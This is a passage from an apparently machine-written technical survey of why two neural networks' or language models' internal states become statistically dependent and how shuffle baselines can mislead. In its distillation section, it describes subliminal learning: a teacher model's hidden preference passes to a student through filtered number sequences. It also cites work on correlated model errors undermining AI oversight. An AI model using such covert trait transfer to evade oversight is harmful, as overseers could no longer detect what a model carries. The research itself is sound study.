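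A network has the echo state property if its past inputs alone determine its state. More precisely, Ortega and Rossmannek (2025), in *Echoes of the Past*, require that exactly one sequence of states be consistent with $f$ for each infinitely long input history. They distinguish this from state forgetting, which means that copies with different starting states always converge if their later inputs are the same. They also show that some of these and related properties imply others only under additional conditions, though researchers often treat them as interchangeable.

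*Learning universal computations with spikes* (2015) gives one sufficient condition: the gap between copies shrinks at least exponentially, at a rate that does not depend on the input. The linear example with $a = 0.9$ satisfies this condition.

Some useful networks do not converge. *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (2020) describes the task of keeping a running total of whole numbers that returns to 0 on reaching $N$. Two copies that start at 0 and 1 and receive the same numbers should always stay one apart. Convergence can also depend on the input. *Transitions in echo index and dependence on input repetitions* (2023) concludes that the echo state property is not guaranteed to hold in practice, because real input streams are never fully predictable.

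Copies that never converge can still be dependent within a single run, like two unconnected pendulum clocks that swing at the same rate. In the counting task, the gap between the two copies' totals is constant, so you can always work out one from the other.

Even chaotic systems, in which tiny differences normally grow, can converge if they receive the same random signal. Toral, Mirasso and colleagues (2001), in *Analytical and Numerical Studies of Noise-induced Synchronization of Chaotic Systems*, simulated

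$$x_{t+1} = \exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{x_t - 0.5}{0.3}\right)^2\right] + \varepsilon\,\xi_t,$$

where $\xi_t$ is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and $\varepsilon$ sets its strength. Copies with different starting values stayed apart without noise. With the same noise and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, they became identical after an initial period, although neither affected the other.

This happens when the largest Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which small gaps grow, is negative. Without noise the exponent was 0.53, so small gaps grew by about 70% per step on average. With noise it was −0.17, so they shrank by about 16% per step on average. The noise pushed the system more often into regions where the function is nearly flat, which brings nearby values closer together.

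Identical states in a simulation are not always evidence of this effect. Toral and colleagues describe an earlier study in which copies of another chaotic system appeared to synchronise. Later researchers showed that the exponent was positive and that the copies had merged only because the computer rounded their values to the same number.

Shared noise can also synchronise systems with a regular cycle, such as pendulum clocks. *An analytical proof for synchronization of stochastic phase oscillator* (2018) proves that this happens under very general conditions, if each system's position in its cycle is enough to describe its behaviour.

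Interaction can weaken synchrony. *Interplay between couplings and common noise in phase synchronization* (2008) analyses pairs of oscillators that influence each other and also receive the same noise. When the noise causes the synchrony, synchrony is stronger when the coupling is weaker, and strongest when there is no coupling. The most synchronised pairs are therefore not necessarily the ones that interact most.

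Whether two copies of a language model reach the same state depends on how much earlier text remains in the prompt. Copies with different opening instructions may never reach exactly the same state, even if all the later text is the same. But if the software deletes old text to save space, and the remaining text is the same for both copies, they will have the same state when they read it.

### Timing and content

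Two systems that receive different inputs can still respond at the same times. Varlet and Grootswagers (2024), in *Measuring information alignment in hyperscanning research with representational analyses*, studied this using electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through scalp sensors. They used existing recordings of 48 people who had each viewed 400 images of 40 kinds of object, alone and without interacting with one another.

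In each of 10,000 simulations, the researchers randomly sorted the 48 people into 24 pseudo-pairs, meaning two people recorded separately but analysed as if they had been together. They then calculated how synchronised each pair's brain activity was in two conditions. In one, the partners saw the same kind of object at the same moment. In the other, the researchers shuffled the order of the objects so that the partners saw different objects at the same moment.

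Synchrony fell only slightly when the objects differed. Around 200 milliseconds after an image appeared, when brain activity usually carries the most information about an object, barely half of the simulations found a statistically significant difference between the conditions. This is probably because any image triggers a large brain response that varies little with what the image shows, so showing images at the same times made the partners' brain activity rise and fall together.

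Varlet and Grootswagers also applied a version of RSA to the same recordings. They calculated how similar each person's responses to different objects were to one another, then compared the resulting tables between partners. With this method, more than 80% of the simulations found a significant difference, so the recordings did contain information about the objects that the usual synchrony measures mostly missed.

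The simulations are too limited to support Varlet and Grootswagers's conclusion that synchrony between brains cannot be a causal mechanism of social behaviour. Tests of ordinary synchrony detected a difference in half of the simulations, far more than the 5% expected by chance, so the measures were at least somewhat sensitive to content. The researchers also averaged each person's responses over many presentations of each kind of object, which makes the regular response to an image clearer than it would be in a single live encounter. The data included no real interaction, so they cannot show how much interaction would add to synchrony.

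A simple model separates the two effects. Suppose two models' states at step $t$ are

$$H_A = m(t) + c_A + e_A, \qquad H_B = m(t) + c_B + e_B.$$

Here $m(t)$ is the average response at that step, $c_A$ and $c_B$ are responses to the particular content, and $e_A$ and $e_B$ are private noise. Let their variances be 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and let the three parts be independent. The correlation depends on whether the models receive the same content, and on whether the researcher mixes samples from different steps:

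| | Same content ($c_A = c_B$) | Unrelated content |
|---|---|---|
| All steps together | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| One step at a time | 0.25 | 0 |

When all the steps are analyzed together, most of the correlation remains even if the models receive unrelated content, and this remaining part comes from timing. Within a single step, $m(t)$ is constant, so any correlation comes from content. A control that changes the content but keeps the schedule therefore removes only the content's contribution. A control that also breaks the schedule removes both contributions, so a large fall in dependence after such a control does not show that the systems were sharing information about content. Varlet and Grootswagers suggest that this may explain the drops in synchrony that earlier studies reported after shuffling their data.

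### Prompts, templates and turn schedules

Language-model agents often receive prompts with the same structure even when their tasks are different. Whether this makes their states dependent is determined by which samples the researcher compares:

| Shared element | When it creates dependence | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) | The instructions differ between episodes | Compare episodes with the same instructions |
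| Template | Samples come from different positions in the text | Compare the same position in each prompt |
| Scenario | Different episodes use different scenarios | Compare episodes with the same scenario |
| Turn schedule | Samples come from different turns | Compare the same turn across conversations |

Suppose one agent sells flights and another sells insurance, in separate conversations with different customers. Each conversation consists of a greeting, a question, an offer and a farewell, and each agent has a neuron that is 1 on the farewell and 0 otherwise. If a researcher pools all four turns, the neurons always match, and their mutual information is 0.81 bits. If the researcher compares only farewells, both neurons are constant, so their mutual information is zero.

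Again, the agents' complete states can share at most the information that their prompts share. Suppose a researcher randomly chooses one of eight equally likely scenarios for each episode, then gives two isolated agents independently drawn names, figures and goals. The prompts share only the scenario, so the agents' states can share up to 3 bits at any given turn. If the researcher also pools ten turns from each episode, and the prompts reveal the turn number, the limit rises to about 6.3 bits.

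A system prompt that never changes cannot create dependence by itself, but it can change how strongly both agents respond to inputs that vary. For example, if both agents have instructions to look for fraud, their states may reflect suspicious details in a shared document more strongly.

Constant instructions can also make independent states look dependent if the measure does not subtract each neuron's average. One such measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two activation vectors. Suppose two copies of a model share a constant component that makes up 90% of the squared length of every state, and the rest of each state is unrelated. Their cosine similarity will be about 0.9 on every sample, even though the states are independent. CKA and correlation avoid this error because they subtract the averages.

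For models in conversation with each other, the transcript is another common input, and it supplies both timing and content.

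## How much dependence comes from training on the same labels or targets?

Two models trained on the same labels tend to respond alike to the same input. This similarity alone does not make their states dependent, because the weights are fixed after training. Training determines which features of the inputs the states reflect, and so how much of the dependence between the two models' inputs carries over to their states.

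A "shared label" can also be something that both models receive during measurement, such as a correct answer or a team name in both prompts. That kind of label is a common input. A training target is different because the model receives it only during training. For example, an image classifier trained on labelled photographs receives only the photograph when it is measured.

### Same class, different images

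Suppose two classifiers, A and B, have learned from the same photographs, which fall into ten equally common classes. Each model's state reveals the class of the photograph it receives and otherwise contains only noise independent of the other model's. A researcher repeatedly picks a class at random and shows A and B different photographs from it, such as two different dogs. The states share log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits of information because each reveals the class of both photographs, even though the models never receive the same image. If the researcher instead picks each model's class independently, the states share no information.

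The limit from the data processing inequality is also 3.32 bits here, because the two photographs have only their class in common. How close the mutual information between the states comes to this limit depends on what the models have learned. Suppose each state reveals only the model's guess at the class. Each guess is right 80% of the time, and the models' mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the other nine classes. The guesses then match on 64% of pairs, and the mutual information is 1.26 bits. If both models guess at random, it is zero.

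If each sample is a separate training run, shared labels can create dependence even when the models' inputs are unrelated. Suppose a coin toss before each run decides whether both models learn to output 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, or the reverse. On one fixed photograph of a cat, their outputs match in every run but vary between runs, so they share 1 bit of information. The labels are an ordinary common cause here because they vary across the samples.

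### Comparing three pairings

The example suggests a control. Let $Y$ be the class of both models' inputs, and assume that each state reveals it. Then

$$I(H_A;H_B) = H(Y) + I(H_A;H_B \mid Y).$$

The first term is the dependence that comes from the class, and the second is whatever else the states share. If the models receive different images, drawn independently within the class, and have no channel between them, the second term is zero. Suppose each photograph also has one of four equally likely backgrounds, unrelated to its class, and both states reveal the background too:

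| Pairing | What the inputs share | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Same image | Class and background | 5.32 bits |
| Same class, different images | Class | 3.32 bits |
| Unrelated images | Nothing | 0 |

The gap between the first two rows measures agreement on details within a class, and the gap between the last two measures agreement on the class. If the states reveal the class imperfectly, the gaps measure these only approximately. In real data, the estimate for unrelated images is often above zero, which shows how much the estimation method overstates dependence.

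To test for interaction, the researcher can open a channel between the models and give them unrelated images. Any dependence beyond the estimation error must then come from the channel or from an overlooked common cause. The researcher should draw the images separately before running the models, because re-pairing old recordings would also remove any dependence that interaction had produced.

A same-class baseline alone is not enough, because real models agree on much more than the class. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared models on ImageNet photographs and written captions of them. Within each ImageNet category, it correlated the distances between items in one model with the distances between the same items in another. Six language models that read the same captions had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. A researcher who subtracted only the same-class value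 could mistake this agreement for interaction.

### Why the same targets lead to similar states

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that two models with identical output probabilities must, under certain conditions, have nearly interchangeable states at their last layer before the output. Their theorem covers models that give each possible target $y$ the probability

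$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^{\top} g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)^{\top} g(y')\big)}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the last layer's state, a list of $M$ numbers, and $g(y)$ is a vector the model learned for target $y$. Standard classifiers and language models such as GPT-2 have this form. For language models, $y$ is the next token.

The theorem has two main assumptions. The models must give the same probability to every target for every input, and the targets must be diverse enough. For a classifier, this means that there are at least $M+1$ classes and that the differences between their vectors point in $M$ independent directions in each model. The proof is short:

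1. Divide the probability of a target $y$ by that of a reference target $y_0$. The sums in the denominators cancel. Since both models give the same ratio, taking logarithms yields
$$\big(g_A(y)-g_A(y_0)\big)^{\top} f_A(x) = \big(g_B(y)-g_B(y_0)\big)^{\top} f_B(x).$$
2. Repeat this for $M$ targets, and put the differences between vectors into the columns of two square matrices, $L_A$ and $L_B$. This gives $L_A^{\top} f_A(x) = L_B^{\top} f_B(x)$.
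3. By the diversity assumption, both matrices are invertible, so
$$f_B(x) = (L_B^{\top})^{-1} L_A^{\top}\, f_A(x).$$

The matrix in the last line is the same for every input, so when both models receive the same inputs, a linear map can predict either state from the other with a held-out $R^2$ of 1. CKA can still be below 1 because the matrix may stretch some directions more than others.

Language models easily have enough targets. GPT-2 has about 50,000 possible target tokens, and the last layer of its smallest version has 768 numbers. A classifier with ten classes meets the condition only if its last layer has nine numbers or fewer.

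The assumption of identical probabilities is much less realistic, so Roeder and colleagues also tested trained models. In a simulation with 18 classes and a two-number state, the states of two networks that started from different random weights had a nearly perfect linear match. They also ran about 2,000 sentences through four sizes of GPT-2. The models' states were more strongly correlated at the last layer, which the theorem covers, than at three earlier layers.

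Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can output almost identical probabilities and still have dissimilar internal states. They measured the difference between the models' outputs by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the probabilities are identical. In their construction, both models group inputs into the same clusters, one per label, but arrange the clusters differently. Making the label vectors longer makes both models more certain of the same labels, so the divergence approaches zero, but the states remain as far from a linear match as before.

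This is possible because the proof of Roeder and colleagues' theorem uses ratios between the probabilities of all the targets, including very unlikely ones. When two models both give the right label a probability near 1, they can give the second-highest probability to different wrong labels with almost no effect on the divergence. Nielsen and colleagues found a similar effect in classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, where some models performed about equally well but had clearly dissimilar states. Such states can still be strongly dependent, since the class can be read from each, but a linear measure would miss part of the dependence.

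Models may also develop similar states when their targets differ. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) proves that, if hidden variables produce the data in a particular way, learning almost any classification task recovers those variables up to a linear transformation. Two networks trained on different labels could therefore have similar states because both recovered the same variables.

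### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a much broader version of this idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, neural networks with different training data, targets and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow larger and more capable.

Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. A vision model processed each image and a language model processed its caption. For each image-caption pair, the researchers listed the ten most similar pairs according to each model and calculated the fraction that appeared on both lists. This score, called mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, was higher for more capable language models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but notes that researchers disagree about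 what the models are converging to.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) weakened the case in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They re-examined 204 pairs of vision and language models, correcting each score for the similarity that shuffled samples would produce. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

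Koepke and colleagues argue that even the agreement between vision and language models about neighbours is coarse. With only 1,024 items to choose from, an item's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. When they searched 15 million items, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in larger collections. The overlap between vision and language models remained stable if the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, which suggests that they agree on broad categories. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, newer language models also did not continue the original trend towards closer agreement with vision models.

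Two models can have a high similarity score without having learned to be similar. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights, but only 0.612 between trained ones. Image classifiers with random weights can also look more alike than trained ones.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) tries to reconcile the two hypotheses by treating similarity measures as stricter or looser criteria. It proposes that the training procedure and objective determine which criteria independently trained models reliably meet. Current evidence supports this more modest position better than convergence on a single model of reality. However, pairs of language models already show high agreement on shared text, so we should expect strong dependence between their states whenever they process the same text.

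### Correcting for shared correct answers

Similar training also shows up in models' answers. Raw agreement is a poor measure of this, because two accurate models will often agree simply by both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right on 81% of questions. They correct for this with a measure called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA):

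$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + \frac{(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}{n-1}.$$

The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the average probability, over the questions, that the models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from its stated probabilities. The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ depends on $p_1$ and $p_2$, the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer, and on the number of options $n$. If $n$ varies, the part of $c_{\text{exp}}$ that depends on $n$ is averaged over the questions. A score of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would, and the maximum score is 1.

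Suppose two models agree on 85% of questions with four options. If each gives the right answer an average probability of 90%, the expected agreement is 81.3% and the score is 0.20. If the average is 50%, the expected agreement is 33.3% and the score is 0.78. Less accurate models can reach 85% agreement only by making many of the same mistakes.

Goel and colleagues applied this measure to 130 language models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same band, to reduce the effect of copying and shared ancestry. More capable models scored higher on the measure, meaning their mistakes were more alike.

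In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used a simpler correction. They looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often the wrong answers matched.

| Question set | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
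| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

On the Hugging Face questions, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same base architecture. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more even after the researchers adjusted for these factors. On HELM, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

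These numbers do not show how much of the agreement comes from shared training. Models rarely choose all the wrong options equally often. If one of three wrong options attracts 70% of mistakes and the other two attract 15% each, models that err independently will agree on 54% of their shared mistakes. That is close to the HELM average, but in this example the agreement comes from the question itself, which is a common input. Errors in the answer key could also contribute, because two models that both give the truly correct answer would be marked as making the same mistake. This would affect accurate models most. A better baseline would estimate the expected agreement on each question separately, using how often models in general choose each wrong option.

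### Distillation and subliminal learning

In distillation, one model (the student) learns from the outputs of another (the teacher). The teacher affects the student's weights during training, but the two need not be connected afterwards. If they aren't, changing the teacher's state at run time doesn't change the student's. But changing the teacher before distillation can change the resulting student, so dependence between them can reflect real influence. Anyone who claims that one model influences another therefore has to specify whether they mean during training or at run time.

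Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, found that a student distilled by minimising KL divergence can match its teacher's predictions without preserving the linear structure of the teacher's internal states. Students' states were more similar to their teachers' when the students were instead trained to match logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities.

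A student can also acquire traits that seem unrelated to its training data. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. A researcher instructs a teacher model to love an animal, such as cats, and asks it to continue sequences of numbers.
2. The researcher removes any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
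3. A student model trains on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about cats.
4. The researcher asks the student for its favourite animal. Students often name the teacher's.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation relies on the student and teacher starting from the same weights. A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Let the teacher's weights differ from the common starting point by a small amount $v$. On an input $x$, its outputs then differ from the student's by about $J_x v$, where $J_x$ describes how sensitive the outputs are to each weight. One small training step towards the teacher's outputs, using squared error, changes the student's weights by

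$$\Delta = \eta\, J_x^{\top} J_x v, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v^{\top}\Delta = \eta\,\lVert J_x v\rVert^2 \ge 0,$$

where $\eta$ is a positive step size. The student's weights therefore never move against the direction in which the teacher's moved, even if $x$ has nothing to do with cats. If the student starts from different weights, its sensitivities are also different, and the argument no longer applies.

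Experiments broadly suggest that a shared origin matters, but transfer can occur without one. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen, two families of language models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used far more data, a million number sequences from a Qwen model that favoured cats. After training on them, a Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers. A Llama student did so in a few per cent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

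Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, separated the effect of the starting weights from that of the order of the training data. They used small Pythia models, all of which had learned from the same collection of text. For each pair, they counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did:

| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median increase in probability among these students |
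|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer was statistically significant in all four conditions, so shared starting weights helped but were not essential. In OLMo models, sharing only the starting weights gave a median increase of 2.1 points, less than the 3.4 points from sharing only the text collection. Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's sequences with random ones that used each number as often as the teacher had. In Pythia, this preserved 40–92% of the transfer within the same model, so part of the signal came from how often the teacher used each number.

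The effect can also depend on the prompt. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the system prompt used in its training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. Untrained models mentioned them in 8.9%. Nief and colleagues also argue that the effect appears only with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, and disappears when all the weights are trained. But Tang and colleagues observed transfer in Pythia after training all the weights.

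### Testing whether weights have a common origin

If two models' weights are public, a researcher can test whether they descend from the same starting weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, does not change what the model computes. Two models with separate random starting weights should therefore match no better in their original order than after a random reordering of one of them. Fine-tuning usually leaves each neuron in place, so related models match much better in the original order.

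In the simplest version of the test, the researcher measures the distance between the two models' weights, then randomly reorders one model's neurons 99 times and measures the distance again each time. If the original distance is the smallest of the 100, the p-value is 0.01. Zhu and colleagues tried this and two more sensitive versions on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture. The tests correctly identified all 69 related pairs, including some in which one model had received extensive further training.

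Comparing outputs was less reliable. Amber started from separate weights, but its next-word probabilities were closer to Llama 2's than CodeLlama's were, even though CodeLlama descends from Llama 2.

In these tests, Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if their starting weights were independent, even if both trained on the same data or one learned from the other's outputs. They ran four tests on two OLMo models that had separate starting weights and trained on the same dataset in different orders. At four points in training, the p-values ranged from 0.03 to 0.93, with no sign of a common origin. The states of two such models could still be strongly dependent when both receive the same prompt. Two fine-tuned copies of one model would not count as independent under this definition, but their states would share no information if each copy received only private inputs.

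## What do shuffled and re-paired baselines rule out?

A dependence score can be well above zero even if two models' states are independent. To find out how high it could be by chance, researchers break up the pairing between the two sets of states and recalculate the score. They may shuffle the samples, shift one recording in time, or pair one model with a partner from another session. Each method removes some sources of dependence and keeps others. If the real score is reliably higher than the baseline, the difference comes from something the method removed. The method often removes much more than interaction, so the difference may have another source.

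### Bias from small samples

A common way to estimate the mutual information between two continuous values is to sort each into bins, count how often each combination of bins occurs, and put these frequencies into the formula. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the average error of this method. A finite sample usually makes a variable look less uncertain than it is, so with $r$ bins and $N$ samples the estimated entropy is about $(r-1)/2N$ nats too low. If the second variable has $s$ bins, the pair has $rs$ possible combinations, so the joint entropy has the largest error. Since mutual information is $H(A)+H(B)-H(A,B)$, its error is about

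$$-\frac{r-1}{2N}-\frac{s-1}{2N}+\frac{rs-1}{2N}=\frac{(r-1)(s-1)}{2N}.$$

With 8 bins per variable and 150 samples, the estimate is therefore about 49/300 = 0.16 nats too high if every bin is used. Two normally distributed variables would need a correlation of 0.53 to have that much mutual information. The formula is only approximate. With 150 samples spread over 64 combinations of bins, the actual excess is closer to 0.19 nats if all combinations are equally likely.

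The bias matters most when the true dependence is weak. In Bâ's example, the mutual information between drivers' ages and the severity of their insurance claims is 0.0097 nats. With 100 samples, the bias is 0.03 nats, about three times the true value.

For independent variables, subtracting the bias centres the estimates on zero, but individual estimates still vary. If the variables are independent, $2N$ times the uncorrected estimate approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $(r-1)(s-1)$ degrees of freedom. With 8 bins per variable and 1,500 samples, the uncorrected estimates average 0.016 nats, and about one in 20 exceeds 0.022 nats.

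Researchers can also measure the bias by shuffling the data. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms* reports shuffling each neuron's data 100 times and using the average shuffled value as the bias. A neuron counted as informative only if its real value exceeded the highest of the 100 shuffled values. Any estimate from a finite sample, including Berg and colleagues' figures for their agents, needs a similar comparison.

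### Wide states and many layers

Measures that do not use bins can have the same problem. CKA, for example, rises with the ratio of neurons to samples even for pure noise, so wider models tend to score higher. Gröger and colleagues compared vision and language models with ratios from 0.19 to 8. Pure noise would give a CKA of 0.16 at the lowest ratio and 0.89 at the highest.

Neighbour overlap, the fraction of nearest neighbours that two models share, is much less sensitive to width. If the models' states are independent, the expected overlap is $k/(n-1)$, where $k$ is the number of neighbours and $n$ is the number of items. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 items, it is about 0.01, however many neurons the models have.

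Searching over layers raises scores further. Researchers often do not know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 32-layer models give 1,024 comparisons. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, even with no dependence between the models. Neighbouring layers have similar states, so the effective number of comparisons is smaller, but deeper models still have more chances to produce a high score.

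### Null calibration

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a procedure that they call null calibration:

1. Calculate the similarity score in the usual way, including any search for the best pair of layers.
2. Randomly reorder one model's samples, using the same new order in all its layers, and repeat the whole calculation, including the search. Do this many times (200 in their simulations).
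3. Put the real and shuffled scores in order and find the threshold $\tau$ that marks the top 5%.
4. If the real score $s$ is no higher than $\tau$, set the calibrated score to zero. Otherwise, for a measure with a maximum of 1, rescale it:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}.$$

For example, a score of 0.92 with a threshold of 0.90 becomes 0.20, while a score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.10 becomes 0.33, so the pair with the lower raw score has more similarity beyond chance.

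The second step has to include the search for the highest-scoring pair of layers. In simulations with random states, the highest CKA score rose with the number of layers. Calibrating the highest score itself corrected for this increase, but calibrating each pair separately and then choosing the highest result did not.

In real language models, calibration weakened the link between CKA and capability but left the link between neighbour overlap and capability almost unchanged. Other measures followed the same pattern. The correlation with capability fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, which compares the overall arrangement of two sets of states, but stayed near 0.87 for a second measure based on neighbours. A version of CKA that is sensitive only to small distances showed no similarity after calibration, so the models' states matched in which items were close together but not in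 how close they were.

The agreement on neighbours also held in a test with videos and text. Neighbour overlap rose with the language model's capability for the two largest video models, while calibrated CKA showed no trend.

None of these models interacted, and the shuffle removed their common input by matching images with the wrong captions. The similarity that survived calibration is therefore evidence of dependence, which we know in this case came from the shared content of the images and captions. If the models had also exchanged messages about the images, the shuffle would have removed the effect of those messages too. So beating a baseline of permuted samples shows that two states are dependent, but it doesn't identify the cause.

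### What each shuffle preserves

Other baselines keep more of the original structure:

| Baseline | What it preserves | What it destroys | What could explain a higher real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuting samples | Each model's set of states, and so the bias from sample size and width | The order of the samples and every link between paired states | Common input, common timing or interaction, or just slow drift if the samples form a sequence |
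| Shifting one series in time | Each series' own drift and rhythm | Links between the two series at particular moments | Common input or interaction |
| Re-pairing across sessions | Whatever is the same in every session, such as a template or turn schedule | The session's own inputs, agreements and interaction | Any of these |
| Re-pairing within the same stimulus | The stimulus and its timing, as well as whatever is the same in every session | Interaction and anything else specific to the pair | Interaction or a common cause specific to the pair |

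Suppose each model's state is the sum of four independent parts: a response to the turn number (variance 0.3), a response to the scenario (0.3), a part specific to the pair (0.1), and private noise (0.3). Partners share everything except the noise, so the correlation between their states is 0.70. Re-pairing models that had the same scenario lowers it to 0.60, re-pairing models from unrelated scenarios lowers it to 0.30, and permuting all the samples lowers it to zero. The gap between the real pairs and the baseline is largest for the full permutation, but at most 0.10 of the real pairs' correlation could come from interaction. Even that part could come from an instruction that only those two models received.

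Studies of people often re-pair participants who received the same stimulus. *Having a chat and then watching a movie* combined people from different pairs who had watched the same videos in the same order. The resulting 198 pseudo-pairs went through the same procedure as the real pairs, except that the two people had not taken part together.

This baseline works only if the stimulus also occurs at the same times in both recordings. *Interpersonal physiological synchrony in piano ensemble performance* paired each pianist with someone from a different duo who had played the same piece, and treated the remaining synchrony as the effect of the shared music and task. But two duos rarely play a piece at the same speed. Unless the researchers align the recordings to the score, a demanding passage may come several seconds earlier for one pianist than for the other. Re-pairing would then remove some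 of the synchrony that the music produces, as well as the synchrony from coordination.

Conversations between language models diverge much more than piano performances do. Two conversations that start from the same scenario may be about different things after a few turns. Both models in a real conversation read the same transcript. Pseudo-pairs from different conversations lack this common input, which could entirely explain a drop in dependence after re-pairing.

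### Samples that form a sequence

Permuting samples gives a valid test only when every order of the samples would be equally likely if the two models' states were independent. Successive states in a conversation usually do not meet this condition, because each depends on much of the same text as the one before.

Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, show that the test can fail badly. In a random walk, each value is the previous value plus a random step. They simulated pairs of independent walks and calculated their distance correlation, a measure from 0 to 1 that can detect nonlinear relationships. The average was about 0.50 for both 50-step and 5,000-step walks, and 82% of the 5,000-step pairs were above 0.3.

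They then tested each pair against 199 random reorderings of one walk, with a false-alarm rate that should have been 5%:

| Number of steps | False alarms for random walks | False alarms for the separate steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94% | 5.0% |
| 500 | 100% | 4.7% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 5.0% |

A random walk tends to stay high or low for long stretches, and the stretches in two unrelated walks often line up. Shuffling breaks up these stretches, so the shuffled walks rarely match as well as the originals. Zhu and Xie prove that the probability of a false alarm approaches 100% as the walks get longer, so more data makes the test worse.

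The last column shows that the test works properly on the steps, so a researcher could compare how two models' states change from turn to turn rather than the states themselves. But this answers a different question, and it does not fully solve the problem if the changes are also related over time.

Shifting one series in time keeps its neighboring values in order. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) describes this as a permutation test that allows only reorderings that preserve dependence over time. *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020) gives a strict version. The researcher calculates the association between the two series with one of them shifted by every number of steps from $-N$ to $N$. To be significant at level $\alpha$, the unshifted value must be among the top $\alpha(N+1)$. With $N = 99$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, that means the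 top five of 199 values, whereas a simple ranking would allow the top nine.

The shifted series must be stationary, meaning that its statistical properties do not change over time. A model's states in a long conversation may not be, because the text it reads keeps growing. Comparing whole sessions avoids this problem. If the sessions are independent and follow the same procedure, the researcher can check whether real partners match better than partners from different sessions, even if every recording drifts. At least four sessions are needed to get a p-value below 0.05. Three sessions allow only six ways of assigning partners, so the p-value cannot be lower than 1/6. A fourth session raises the number of assignments to 24 and lowers the minimum p-value to 1/24, or about 0.04.

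If a researcher generated one of the series at random, they can also generate many alternative versions of it and check whether the other series is more closely related to the real one. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes how neuroscientists can do this with a random task sequence and brain activity. A researcher could do the same with a randomly generated sequence of inputs to AI agents, since slow drift in an agent's states would affect the comparison with every version equally.

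### False connections between people who never met

Burgess tested the phase-locking value and four other measures in two ways. The first test used the simulated brain rhythms mentioned earlier, separately varying how regular the rhythms were and how closely their deviations from a regular cycle were related. A good measure should respond to the relationship and not to the regularity.

| Measure | Score with no coupling | Variation in scores due to coupling | Variation due to regularity |
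|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.65 | 18% | 77% |
| Phase-locking value | 0.58 | 16% | 76% |
| Partial directed coherence | 0.19 | About 1% | 86% |
| Circular correlation | About 0 | 99% | Less than 1% |
| Mutual information | Slightly above 0 | 96% | 0% |

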